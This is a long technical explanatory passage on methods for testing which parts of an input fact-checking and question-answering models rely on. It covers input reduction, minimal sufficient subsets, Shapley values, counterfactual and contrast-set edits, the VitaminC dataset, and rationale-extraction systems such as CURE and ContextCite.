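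Carter and colleagues give the number of runs as O(p²k) for p pieces and k subsets. A search over p pieces takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 runs, which is 10 for four phrases and 210 for 20 words. Later searches take fewer runs because they start with fewer pieces.

The method guarantees that masking any one piece of a subset it finds, with everything outside the subset already masked, takes the confidence below τ. When the search reached that subset, it masked the piece whose masking lowered the confidence least, and even that took the confidence below τ.

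Masking all the subsets together also takes the model's confidence below τ, since the search continues until this happens. If τ is the point where the model changes its decision, the decision must change. If τ is higher than that, the model might keep its decision. For example, its confidence could fall from 0.95 to 0.85, below a τ of 0.90, and it could still answer REFUTES.

The search returns nothing if the model reaches τ with every piece masked. Carter and colleagues treat such a prediction as a default that no part of the input explains. In fact-checking, this would happen if the claim's wording or the model's memory were enough to reach τ, which is another reason to run the query-only test first.

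Carter and colleagues tried the method on beer reviews, using a model that predicted ratings for aroma and other qualities. In one review, they found three separate subsets that each supported a high aroma rating. They also took selections of the same length from rankings calculated once for the whole review, including a leave-one-out ranking, but these selections often fell well short of the threshold.

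Neither search is certain to find the smallest possible subset. The result is only guaranteed to be 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one remaining piece would change the prediction. Removing two pieces together might still leave it unchanged. Suppose a program scores a review by adding 1 for its appearance, adding 0.6 for its smell and subtracting 0.6 for its taste. The total is 1, and leaving out any one of these changes it, but leaving out smell and taste together keeps it at 1.

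*SkillReducer* (2026) uses a related search, delta debugging, to shorten the descriptions an AI agent uses to choose a skill for a task. Delta debugging comes from software testing, where it shrinks an input that makes a program fail. It tries large chunks first and then smaller ones, and it assumes that adding text back never breaks a subset that works. Under that assumption, a 1-minimal subset contains no smaller subset that works. The assumption often fails for language models, because an extra word can lower their confidence.

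### Questions reduced to two words

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to SQuAD, a dataset of questions answered by phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. They shortened the question but not the paragraph. Their model, DrQA, predates BERT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The search cut questions to an average of 2.27 words without changing the model's answer. For example, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". It gave the same answer when the question was just "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

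When people answered the questions, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 on the original questions to 31.7 on the reduced ones. Given a choice between a reduced question and one cut to the same length at random, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

In another example, a paragraph named the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. The search removed "Broncos" first. Without it, a human reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model remained confident in the right answer.

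### Did the model use only those words?

These results could mean that the model answered the original question from "did" alone. They could also mean that it used more of the question but was overconfident on fragments, so its confidence stayed high after the useful words were removed. In the second case, the fragment shows how the model behaves on strange inputs but is weak evidence of how it made the original prediction.

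The uranium example has the same ambiguity. The phrase "In 1935" gives a year but no event, so a careful reader given only that phrase would answer NEI. A model that answers REFUTES may always compare only the years, or it may check the event when the sentence mentions one and guess otherwise.

Feng and colleagues favoured overconfidence. To reduce it, they trained the model further on a mixture of ordinary and reduced questions, maximising

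Σ log p(correct answer | ordinary question) + λ Σ H(reduced question)

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when the model is most uncertain, and λ sets how much the second part counts. After this training, the search could cut SQuAD questions only to 4.97 words on average, and people's F1 score on the reduced questions rose to 51.6. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Training on randomly shortened questions did not have the same benefit.

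The result shows that a model can be less confident on fragments without losing accuracy. It doesn't establish how the earlier model answered, because the training may also have changed which words the model uses.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested several explanations on newer models. They reasoned that if poor confidence estimates caused the problem, it should be milder in BERT and XLNet, because pretrained models like these estimate their confidence better. But with BERT, SQuAD questions still shrank from 11.5 words or word pieces to 2.3, and in 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question. This is weak evidence against overconfidence as the explanation, because a model can estimate its confidence well on ordinary text and badly on fragments.

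However, the fragments were not random. Longpre and colleagues compared fragments from copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. These fragments scored 57.1% on a measure of word overlap, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. Fragments found with one model also helped models trained on other datasets, closing on average 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened and full questions.

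That second result is stronger evidence that the fragments contain useful information. A search keeps only fragments that preserve the original model's answer, so success on them is guaranteed for that model but not for one that wasn't used in the search. Feng and colleagues had found something similar on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A second model gave the same prediction for 81.3% of the 150 fragments they tried.

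Longpre and colleagues also trained models to be less confident on fragments. This lowered F1 by an average of 2.7 points on datasets from other sources, although the effect varied widely. If the fragments had contained only misleading shortcuts, this training should have raised F1.

A fragment can contain useful information without being the only text the model used. For SQuAD, the most common fragment was an empty question. In these cases, 40% of the total, the model gave the same answer from the paragraph alone. But it might still give a different answer to another question about the same paragraph, which would show that it uses the question.

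Which part of an input preserves a prediction can depend heavily on the model, as an experiment with images shows. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues, who also developed sufficient input subsets, kept the 5% of pixels in each picture that best preserved a classifier's confidence. One classifier named the object correctly from its own selections 94.8% of the time. A copy trained from a different starting point was correct 25.8% of the time on the same selections, with 10% expected by chance. Even so, new classifiers trained on such selections were almost as accurate as classifiers trained on full images.

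Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns from the dataset. But some of the accuracy may come from the pixels' positions. The search chose pixels to support the original classifier's prediction, so where they are could reveal the label to a new classifier, as in the hidden codes described earlier.

One way to test whether a model relies on a fragment is to put the other words back in different combinations. If any combination changes the prediction, the fragment alone did not determine it. If none does, both readings remain possible, and telling them apart requires a sentence in which 1935 is the date of something else (see the next section).

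### Several minimal subsets

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset as a part of the input from which the model makes almost the same prediction as from the full input, but not from any smaller part of that subset. An input can have several such subsets.

They illustrate this with simple programs whose rules are known. One program rates a beer's taste by the strongest sentiment it finds in a review. In "Tastes good, refreshing", the words "good" and "refreshing" each have a sentiment score of 0.6. "Tastes" with "good" is a minimal sufficient subset, and so is "Tastes" with "refreshing", so it would be arbitrary to call either one the reason for the rating.

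Many methods return only one subset. The search by Carter and colleagues would also miss the second one here, because its subsets can't overlap and the first already uses "Tastes". The same would happen with a stricter fact-checking model that needed both an event and a date. The search might find "was discovered" with "in 1935" and then mask both, leaving "before the Second World War" without its event. A tester can look for overlapping subsets by masking only one piece of the first and searching again.

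Masking can also create a subset that meets both conditions but played no part in the original prediction. In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing," the program links each sentiment word to the nearest quality, so the first "amazing" determines the taste rating. But when only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are left, the program links those two and gives the same rating.

A minimal subset can also leave out information that the program used. Another of their programs adds up the scores for every quality. If a review describes an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, the scores for smell and taste cancel out. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are then enough to reproduce the total, so the minimal subset omits the smell and taste even though the program counted both.

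Camburu and colleagues compare minimal subsets with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among those who contributed. The Shapley value of a piece is the average change it makes when the pieces are added in every possible order. With two date phrases, "in 1935" comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. Using the probabilities from the start of this section, its value is

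½ × (0.94 − 0.35) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.93) = 0.305

The table compares this model with an invented one that gives REFUTES a probability of 0.95 if both phrases are present and 0.35 otherwise. The verb and the name stay in place throughout.

| Measure | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of "in 1935" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out effect of "before the Second World War" | 0.01 | 0.60 |
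| Shapley value of "in 1935" | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| Shapley value of "before the Second World War" | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | Two, with one phrase each | One, with both phrases |

Shapley values give both phrases credit, which the leave-one-out test doesn't do for the first model. But the values are almost the same for the two models, so they don't show whether one phrase would have been enough, whereas the subsets do. Camburu and colleagues suggest using both Shapley values and subsets, since each reveals something the other can miss.

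### Sufficient and necessary sets

In the first model, "in 1935" is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because the model can use the other date phrase. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives precise definitions of both terms. Let f(x) be the prediction from the full input, and f(S) the average prediction when the pieces in a set S stay fixed and random values replace the rest. Let f(∅) be the average when random values replace everything. For a small tolerance ε:

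S is sufficient if |f(x) − f(S)| ≤ ε

S is necessary if |f(everything except S) − f(∅)| ≤ ε

A set is necessary if removing it leaves the model with about as much support for its prediction as it would have with no input. The definition applies to the whole set, so a single piece of it may be unnecessary.

In the uranium example, let ε be 0.05 and treat the masked probabilities as these averages. Keeping only "In 1935" gives 0.92, which is within ε of 0.95, so the phrase is sufficient. It is not necessary, because removing it leaves 0.93, far above the 0.40 for a fully masked sentence. The two date phrases together are sufficient and necessary, since keeping only them gives 0.94 and removing them leaves 0.35.

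A sufficient set must share at least one piece with every necessary set if it stays sufficient when any other pieces are added and f(x) and f(∅) differ by more than 2ε. If the two sets had no piece in common, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the prediction would have to be within ε of both f(x) and f(∅), which is impossible.

The paper recommends searching for a small set that does well on both measures, using a weight to set their relative importance. For redundant cues, this favours the pair of date phrases over either one alone. The paper reports tests on tabular data and images, so the approach's usefulness for text is still unproven.

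Kamp and colleagues found that good sufficiency scores did not predict how easily models learned to recognise the words in a rationale, although they had expected a relationship. The scores also did not predict whether the attention training described earlier would make a model more accurate. The study measured sufficiency by cutting texts to the words that people had marked as the rationale, not to minimal subsets found by search, and its four models were small, with at most 160 million parameters.

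### Reducing the input of large language models

Recent studies have applied similar methods to large language models. They show how these searches behave with newer models, but their percentages don't apply to sentences selected by a fact-checking system, because none of the studies reduced such a sentence.

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) shortened the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. They repeatedly cut the step whose removal seemed to do the least harm. On average, this eliminated 46% of the steps, and the model kept its answer in 86% of cases. With GPT-5 on school mathematics problems, the average number of steps fell from 9.8 to 3.8, and the model kept its answer in 96% of cases.

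The model could still read the original problem, so it may have worked out some of the deleted steps again. For this reason, Chowdhury and Manocha don't claim that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation. They also warn that duplicate steps can each look unimportant in a leave-one-out test, as the two date phrases do.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used delta debugging to shorten a worked example in a prompt. The example showed a model how to turn requests for Python code into logical expressions. The search kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same expressions for two test tasks, and it checked the result with a second run. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters across six models and two randomness settings, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%.

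The shortened examples did not always work for other models. Each of the six models' shortened examples was tested on the other five models. With randomness turned off, 22 of these 30 pairings produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The example shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked for none of the other models. A minimal subset therefore depends on the model as well as the text. All the shortened versions came from one original example, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

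In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. The new prompts averaged between 4% and 25% of the original length, depending on the method and model. The outputs had an average similarity of about 0.89 to the originals on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can miss nuances. Rewriting also can't show which original words mattered, because the short version may express the same information in new words.

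Large language models do much worse when a fixed rule chooses which words to remove. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) filtered questions by word class and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest filter removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, while stricter ones kept only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell even with the mildest filter, and sometimes dropped below 10% with stricter ones. The models also often wrote longer answers. With the mildest filter, GPT-5.4 read about 15 fewer tokens (words or parts of words) per question but produced 18 more.

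A search checks the prediction after every deletion and keeps the words the model needs for that input, whereas a filter removes the same kinds of words from every input. If a search reduces a sentence to "in 1935", the model can reach its answer from that phrase and the claim. The model may still need the other words to answer correctly for a claim about something else.

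## Changing a fact in the sentence instead of removing it

A tester can replace the date in the uranium sentence with a different one instead of cutting the sentence down to a fragment. This is a counterfactual edit, which changes one fact in the text to see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

### The paired test

A single edit proves little if the model changes its answer after almost any alteration. The test therefore uses two edits, made separately to the same sentence:

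1. Run the model on the query and the original sentence.
2. Change one fact that bears on the query, and write down the label that is now correct.
3. Go back to the original sentence and reword it without changing its meaning.
4. Run the model on each edited sentence, with the query unchanged.

In the uranium example, the first edit changes "1935" to "2005", the year in the claim. The edited sentence is false but supports the claim. The second edit changes "discovered" to "found", and REFUTES is still correct. A model that uses the date should change its prediction after the first edit but not after the second.

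| After "1935" becomes "2005" | After "discovered" becomes "found" | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to SUPPORTS | Keeps REFUTES | The answer depends on the year and not on the exact verb |
| Switches to SUPPORTS | Changes its label | The year matters, but the model may also need the claim's own verb, or may react to any change |
| Keeps REFUTES | Keeps REFUTES | There is no sign that the year matters, and the answer may come from memory, the claim's wording or a default |
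| Keeps REFUTES | Changes its label | The answer depends on the wording, with no sign that the year matters |

If the model itself selects the sentence, an edit can also change the selection. In the invented scores given earlier, the discovery sentence had a confidence of 3.0. If an edit lowered this below 0.9, the model would answer from the claim alone. The tester should check that the model still selects the edited sentence, or read the prediction for that sentence directly.

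Even the best result doesn't show that the model compares dates. The made-up classifier that counts shared words passes both parts of the test, because only the first edit gives the sentence every content word of the claim. But if the claim gave the correct year, 1935, the original sentence would already contain every content word, and changing "discovered" to "found" would wrongly change the classifier's answer from SUPPORTS to REFUTES. Rewording is a harder test when the sentence supports the claim, because a model can't pass by answering REFUTES by default.

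### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a general method for testing models with small edits. Experts on a dataset slightly alter an example from its test set, usually to change the correct label, and the variants form a contrast set. In one example, the man in the text is "a dissolute alcoholic", and the question is whether he is likely to drink every other night. In the edited text, he keeps very healthy habits, which reverses the answer.

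Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and estimated that one person can write about 1,000 examples in a week. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original test sets, by up to 25%. The experts wrote the edits without consulting a model, because edits chosen to defeat one model would reflect that model's particular weaknesses.

A model counts as consistent on a set only if it labels every example in the set correctly. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If two versions of a sentence give a claim opposite labels, a model that ignores the sentence labels half the examples correctly but is consistent on none of the pairs.

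### VitaminC

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia revisions that change a fact in a sentence. They used a BERT classifier to select the sentences most likely to contain a factual change from about 200 million revisions. Annotators examined 304,671 of these sentences and found a factual change in 107,056 (35%).

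For each of these revisions, annotators wrote two claims where they could. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the opposite. In one revision, total sales of the Toyota Prius family went from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so one claim puts sales below 5 million and the other above. Annotators avoided copying exact figures where possible, so that counting shared words would not reveal the label. Schuster and colleagues also added 163,180 pairs made by editing FEVER sentences, in the same way as symmetric FEVER, which brought the total to 488,904 pairs.

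They then trained two sizes of ALBERT with and without VitaminC. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the prediction changed when the evidence did. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training data | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on real Wikipedia revisions | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ALBERT, FEVER | 95.1 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Smaller ALBERT, FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
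| Larger ALBERT, FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| Larger ALBERT, FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 88.9 | 90.9 |

The smaller model trained on FEVER alone was 95% accurate, but it kept its prediction in more than four out of ten cases where the evidence had switched between supporting and refuting the claim. Adding training data from MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, raised the share of changed predictions only to 61.9%.

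Some of the gain from VitaminC was to be expected, since its training data include edited FEVER sentences. The gain was smaller on claims that contestants wrote to fool models trained on FEVER, with the smaller model's accuracy rising from 62.0% to 68.8%.

### Edits to numbers

Qwen3-8B, a newer model, does much better on VitaminC without any training on it. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested the model on 5,227 pairs in which the two versions of the sentence differ only in a number. It labelled both versions correctly in 84.3% of pairs.

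Aarnes and Setty also trained the model on claims with altered numbers, leaving the evidence unchanged. Its accuracy on true claims made false by an edit rose from 62.8% to 97.7%, but its score on the VitaminC pairs fell to 54.5%. For example, it classified "$24.9 million" as supporting a claim of "more than $25 million". They conclude that the model had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough for the altered claims but not for claims about a limit.

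Training on VitaminC's revisions instead raised the pair score to 96.6%, but the resulting model did badly on altered claims. Only a model trained on both kinds of edit handled both. A tester who wants to know how a model uses a sentence should therefore edit the sentence, because a model that responds well to edited claims may not respond well to edited sentences.

Training on altered claims helped most when the new number was within 25% of the old one and least when it differed by more than 100%, which suggests that before this training, the model missed small changes more often than large ones. A tester who changes 1935 only to a distant year such as 2005 may overestimate how well the model detects changed dates.

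### Agents that look for evidence

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied both halves of the paired test to agents that search for passages, read them and cite them in an answer. The agents are based on Qwen2.5-7B and were trained with a method that estimates the value of a decision by replaying it with a different action. For each type of edit, Meng and colleagues tested agents from eight training runs on 300 pairs of original and edited evidence.

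| Edit to the evidence | Correct response | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the answer | 92.2% |
| Irrelevant text added | Keep the answer | 93.8% |
| Needed evidence deleted | Find other support or decline to answer | 74.8% |
| Relation changed, such as who founded something | Change the answer | 69.4% |
| Value changed, such as a date | Change the answer | 71.0% |
| Scope changed, such as "none" to "not all" | Change the answer | 62.3% |

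The four edits that change the meaning average 69.4%. One of them is a deletion, and the other three average 67.5%.

An agent that ignored every edit would score 100% on paraphrases, so the 92.2% means little by itself, but it is useful as a control. The agents usually kept their answers when only the wording changed, so their responses to the other edits were probably not just reactions to unfamiliar wording. The lower figures may understate how often the agents responded to a changed fact, because an answer counted as a success only if its citation also followed the change.

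### Evidence edited to mislead

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) edited evidence to test whether a model that already has the correct answer keeps it when given false evidence, so they counted keeping the original answer as a success. In a test of whether the model uses the evidence, the same result would count as a failure.

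GPT-4o altered the evidence for claims from fact-checking websites and other sources. Entity edits replace names and other key details with others of the same type. Semantic edits rewrite the passage so that its overall meaning conflicts with the original. The table covers claims that a model had judged correctly every time it was asked without evidence.

| Model | Kept its verdict | Followed the edited evidence |
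|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 70.0% |

Every model except Llama3-8B switched away from a correct verdict more often after semantic edits than after entity edits. But semantic edits change so much of the passage at once that someone testing a single piece of information can't tell which part changed the answer.

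Sun and colleagues also had three annotators judge the quality of 100 sampled edits. By majority vote, 95 still concerned the claim, 91 contained the intended conflict and 88 pointed clearly to the intended wrong verdict. Of the entity edits, 90% met this last criterion, compared with 86% of the semantic edits.

If the sample is typical, about 12% of the edits did not clearly call for a new verdict, and a model that kept its answer in those cases made no mistake. That could explain at most 12 of the 72 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3. But some edits may have been less suitable than the audit suggests. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is about Russian troops capturing a Ukrainian village, and the edited evidence describes an operation launched from Germany into Poland. A sensible reader would call this evidence irrelevant, but the models could only answer "support" or "refute",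 so it was reasonable for them to rely on memory.

### Word order and small words

The edits described so far mostly change content words such as names, numbers and verbs. A sentence also carries information in the order of its words and in small words such as "not" and "before".

Early experiments shuffled words to test whether models use word order. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled the words in sentence pairs and found that the leading models of the time mostly gave the same labels as before. Some scrambled versions even received the correct label when the original had not. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) proposes correcting this in BERT-based models by training them on equal numbers of ordinary and scrambled examples, with the scrambled ones labeled "invalid". After this training, the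 models no longer gave the original answer for most scrambled examples. Evidently they could detect word order, but ordinary training had done little to encourage it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Shuffling a sentence's words also has the same weakness as cutting it to a fragment. A model may rely on word order in a normal sentence and still guess the original label from a shuffled one.

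A better test rearranges the words into another normal sentence with a different meaning. Both of these sentences contain the same words:

- "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster, whose biography appeared in 2005."
- "It was discovered in 2005 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster, whose biography appeared in 1935."

For the claim that the discovery was in 2005, the correct labels are REFUTES and SUPPORTS. The classifier that counts shared words answers SUPPORTS both times, and so does a model that only checks whether the claim's year appears in the sentence. To get both right, a model has to connect each year with its event. Input reduction left open whether a model that keeps its answer when the sentence is cut to "in 1935" also ignores the event when it reads the full sentence, and this test can help answer that.

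Similar tests can add or change a small word. If the claim gives the date as 1935, adding "not" before "discovered" changes the label from SUPPORTS to REFUTES but keeps every content word. In an example from Gardner and colleagues, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career.

The scope edits by Meng and colleagues are a more recent test of this kind, and they had the lowest success rate of the six types. In one case, the question is whether none of six sensors passed calibration, and the edit changes "none" to "not all" in the evidence. The new sentence leaves the question open, since it would still be true if every sensor had failed. One agent continued to answer that none had passed. Another answered that some had, which doesn't follow either. The second agent responded to the change but misread it, while the first may not have used it at all.

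### The new word has associations of its own

Replacing a word removes the old word and adds a new one, and either change could affect the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues omitted words for this reason.

The word-counting classifier shows the problem clearly. The table shows its answers to the 2005 claim alongside those of a model that compares the dates of discovery.

| What the sentence gives as the date | Model that compares dates | Classifier that counts words |
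|---|---|---|
| 1935 | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| No date | NEI | REFUTES |
| 2005 | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| 1936 | REFUTES | REFUTES |

Changing 1935 to 2005 switches the classifier's answer, although 1935 had no effect on its original prediction. This is due entirely to 2005, which matches a word in the claim. The switch shows that the prediction depends on which year is in that position, but not that the model needed 1935 to reach its first answer.

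The argument for replacement is that omission has a confound too, because it leaves the text incomplete and so makes the test depend on how well the model recognises missing information. A replacement gives the sentence a definite new verdict, so the test also works with models that have no NEI label. Some omissions leave no gap. Deleting "not", for example, produces a complete sentence with the opposite meaning, which is a counterfactual edit. Atanasova and colleagues tried to avoid omissions that would turn support into refutation or refutation into support.

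Changing a fact and hiding it can give very different impressions of the same model. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the number in a true claim with a random one, GPT-5.4 Pro labelled the new claim false in 90.1% of cases. When they covered the number with # symbols, it answered "false" in only 17.0%. The study counted "false" as correct both times, but a claim with a hidden number is arguably neither true nor false, and the model had no third option. A tester who only covered the numbers might have concluded that they hardly affected the model's answers. The study edited claims, but the same could happen with edits to evidence.

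Schuster and colleagues suggest a way to connect the methods by describing a sentence with masked words as an incomplete revision, in which the missing words will decide the verdict. A tester can mask the year, then fill the gap with several others. For the uranium claim, 1936 is a useful control because it is as new to the sentence as 2005 but leaves the correct label unchanged. If the model still predicts REFUTES with 1936, 1950 and 1890 but switches with 2005, the presence of a new word alone can't explain the switch.

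### When the model does not respond

A change of label has a clear cause if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The tester altered one thing, so that alteration made the difference. An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because the model might keep REFUTES after 1935 becomes 2005 for any of these reasons:

- It did not use the year.
- Another phrase, such as "before the Second World War", still contradicts the claim.
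- It remembers the real date and trusts its memory over the edited sentence.
- It read the new year but drew the wrong conclusion, like the model that accepted $24.9 million as more than $25 million.
- The edit was faulty and did not change the correct label.

Memorized facts make the results of this test especially hard to interpret, because the edit creates a conflict that did not exist before. The original date matched what the model had memorized, so the model may have used the date in the sentence then and ignored it only once it conflicted with memory. If the model's answer doesn't follow the edit, that is evidence about how it handles false statements, but only weak evidence about how it made its original prediction.

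Gardner and colleagues describe a seemingly opposite asymmetry. They caution that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a wrong answer proves the model has a fault, but right answers can't prove it has none, since nobody can write every possible edit. The two points are compatible because a failure to respond to a sound edit shows that the model answers incorrectly, but doesn't show that it ignored the fact.

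A tester can narrow down the reasons for a failure. A large drop in the probability of REFUTES shows that the edit had an effect, even if the label stayed the same. Editing both date phrases together rules out the second phrase as the cause. To reduce the influence of memory, the tester can use invented names, as Meng and colleagues do in their example cases about a "Cedar Museum" and a "Meridian Observatory". If the claim and the sentence both concerned an invented isotope and an invented physicist, there would be no real date for the model to have memorized. This would test a slightly different query, but if the model followed the edit there and not in the original, memory would be the most likely explanation.

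## Producing rationales smaller than a sentence

The tests described so far start with a displayed sentence and then test parts of it, which takes extra model runs for every sentence. A system could instead select words or phrases from the start, as FRESH does. If a predictor received the claim and only "discovered in 1935" from the evidence, a user would know that it could not have used the discoverer's name from the evidence. Selecting such small pieces has drawbacks, and several methods that score or cite small pieces of text don't provide this guarantee.

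### Selecting words and sentences together

In *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) describe CURE, a system that learns to select sentences and words at the same time. They found that sentence-level rationales contain irrelevant words. In one HoVer example, the evidence mentions a "994 km tract" of wetlands, but the claim has nothing to do with size. They also found that methods that select words directly often take them from irrelevant sentences.

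CURE explains a trained fact-checking model whose parameters stay frozen. Two small networks, called explainers, read the model's internal representations of the claim and the evidence. One gives each token a mask value of about 0 or 1, and the other does the same for each sentence. A token stays in the input only if its own mask and its sentence's mask both keep it. The frozen model then makes a prediction from the claim and the remaining tokens.

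The explainers learn by minimising a weighted sum of five losses:

- The fidelity loss is the distance between the model's logits from the full input and from the masked input.
- The consistency loss grows when the token explainer and the sentence explainer favour different sentences.
- The sentence loss penalises departures from the sentences that people marked as evidence.
- The token loss penalises departures from importance scores based on gradients. Si and colleagues used these because human marks for single words are expensive.
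- The sparsity loss adds up the tokens' scores, so keeping fewer tokens lowers it.

Suppose the full evidence about uranium-235 gives SUPPORTS and REFUTES logits of −1.0 and 3.0, and the masked evidence gives −0.8 and 2.9. The fidelity loss is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22. If the masked evidence instead gave 0.5 and 0.6, the label would still be REFUTES, but the loss would be 2.83. Fidelity is therefore a stricter requirement than keeping the label.

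Si and colleagues tested CURE on HoVer with five pieces of evidence per claim, some of them irrelevant. The fact-checking model labelled 80.0% of claims correctly from the full evidence and 77.0% from the text that CURE kept. The table compares CURE with four other methods. Of these, SHAP estimates Shapley values, integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and VMASK learns word masks while training its own classifier.

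| Method | Accuracy | Distance from the original logits | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 77.0% | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| VMASK | 74.4% | – | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 59.8% | 2.61 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 50.0% | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| LIME | 50.0% | 0.84 | 0.17 |

CURE's distance is short partly because its training minimises that distance directly. Accuracy is a looser measure of whether the kept words reproduce the model's predictions. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.0%, so masking changed at least 3% of the labels, but it may have changed more, since some could have switched from wrong to right.

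CURE also keeps a lot of text. It retained about 70% of the tokens in the sentences that people had marked as evidence and 18% of the tokens in other sentences. DIFFMASK, another system that learns masks for a frozen model, retained only 18% of the tokens in evidence sentences and 6% of those in the others. Its accuracy was lower, at 71.5%, and its logits were much further from the originals, at an average distance of 1.16.

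### Agreement with annotators and evidence of use

To see whether CURE picked the words people would, Si and colleagues had three annotators mark 150 HoVer examples token by token. The annotators kept only 20% of the tokens. CURE's selections correlated with theirs at 0.43, far above the other methods.

Much of that agreement could come from choosing the right sentences. Suppose three of the five pieces of evidence are relevant, all five are equally long, and annotators mark a third of the words in each relevant one, or 20% of all words. A system that kept every word of the three relevant pieces and dropped the other two would have a correlation of 0.41 with the annotators, although it made no choice between words within a sentence. If annotators still marked 20% of all words, the correlation would be 0.61 with two relevant pieces and 0.25 with four. CURE's 0.43 is therefore weak evidence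 that it finds the right words inside a sentence.

The human sentence labels used in training probably helped with this. When Si and colleagues left them out, accuracy on HoVer fell from 77.0% to 73.0%, and the distance from the original logits rose from 0.23 to 0.35. But on PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims, the distance fell from 0.32 to 0.26, so human guidance doesn't reliably lead to words that better reproduce the model's prediction. Leaving out the gradient scores made almost no difference on HoVer.

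The fidelity result is better evidence of what the model uses than the agreement with annotators, because it comes from running the model without the masked words. However, the explainers choose words after reading representations of the whole input. The frozen model can't learn a hidden code from their choices, but the explainers may learn which fragments push it towards its original answer, even if it first reached that answer another way. CURE also doesn't check that every remaining word is needed, whereas a search for a minimal sufficient subset does.

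Si and colleagues also had people rate the "faithfulness" of 50 rationales by how well the selected words led them to the model's label, and CURE scored best. But a person can guess a label from words that the model ignored, so under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions this rating is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Scoring the sentences a language model reads

CURE needs access to a model's internal representations and a training set with marked sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, need neither. Their method scores parts of the context, meaning the documents that a language model reads along with a question, by how much each part contributed to the response. It works as follows:

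1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the context, giving each one a 50% chance of staying.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would now generate its original response.
3. Repeat with new random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present.

Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fitted model is

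ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

and the weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. Suppose b is −3, one sentence has a weight of 4, another has a weight of 2, and all other weights are zero. With both sentences present, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is 0.95. Removing the first lowers the probability to 0.27, removing the second lowers it to 0.73, and removing both lowers it to 0.05.

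The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas a leave-one-out test would have needed 98. This still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel.

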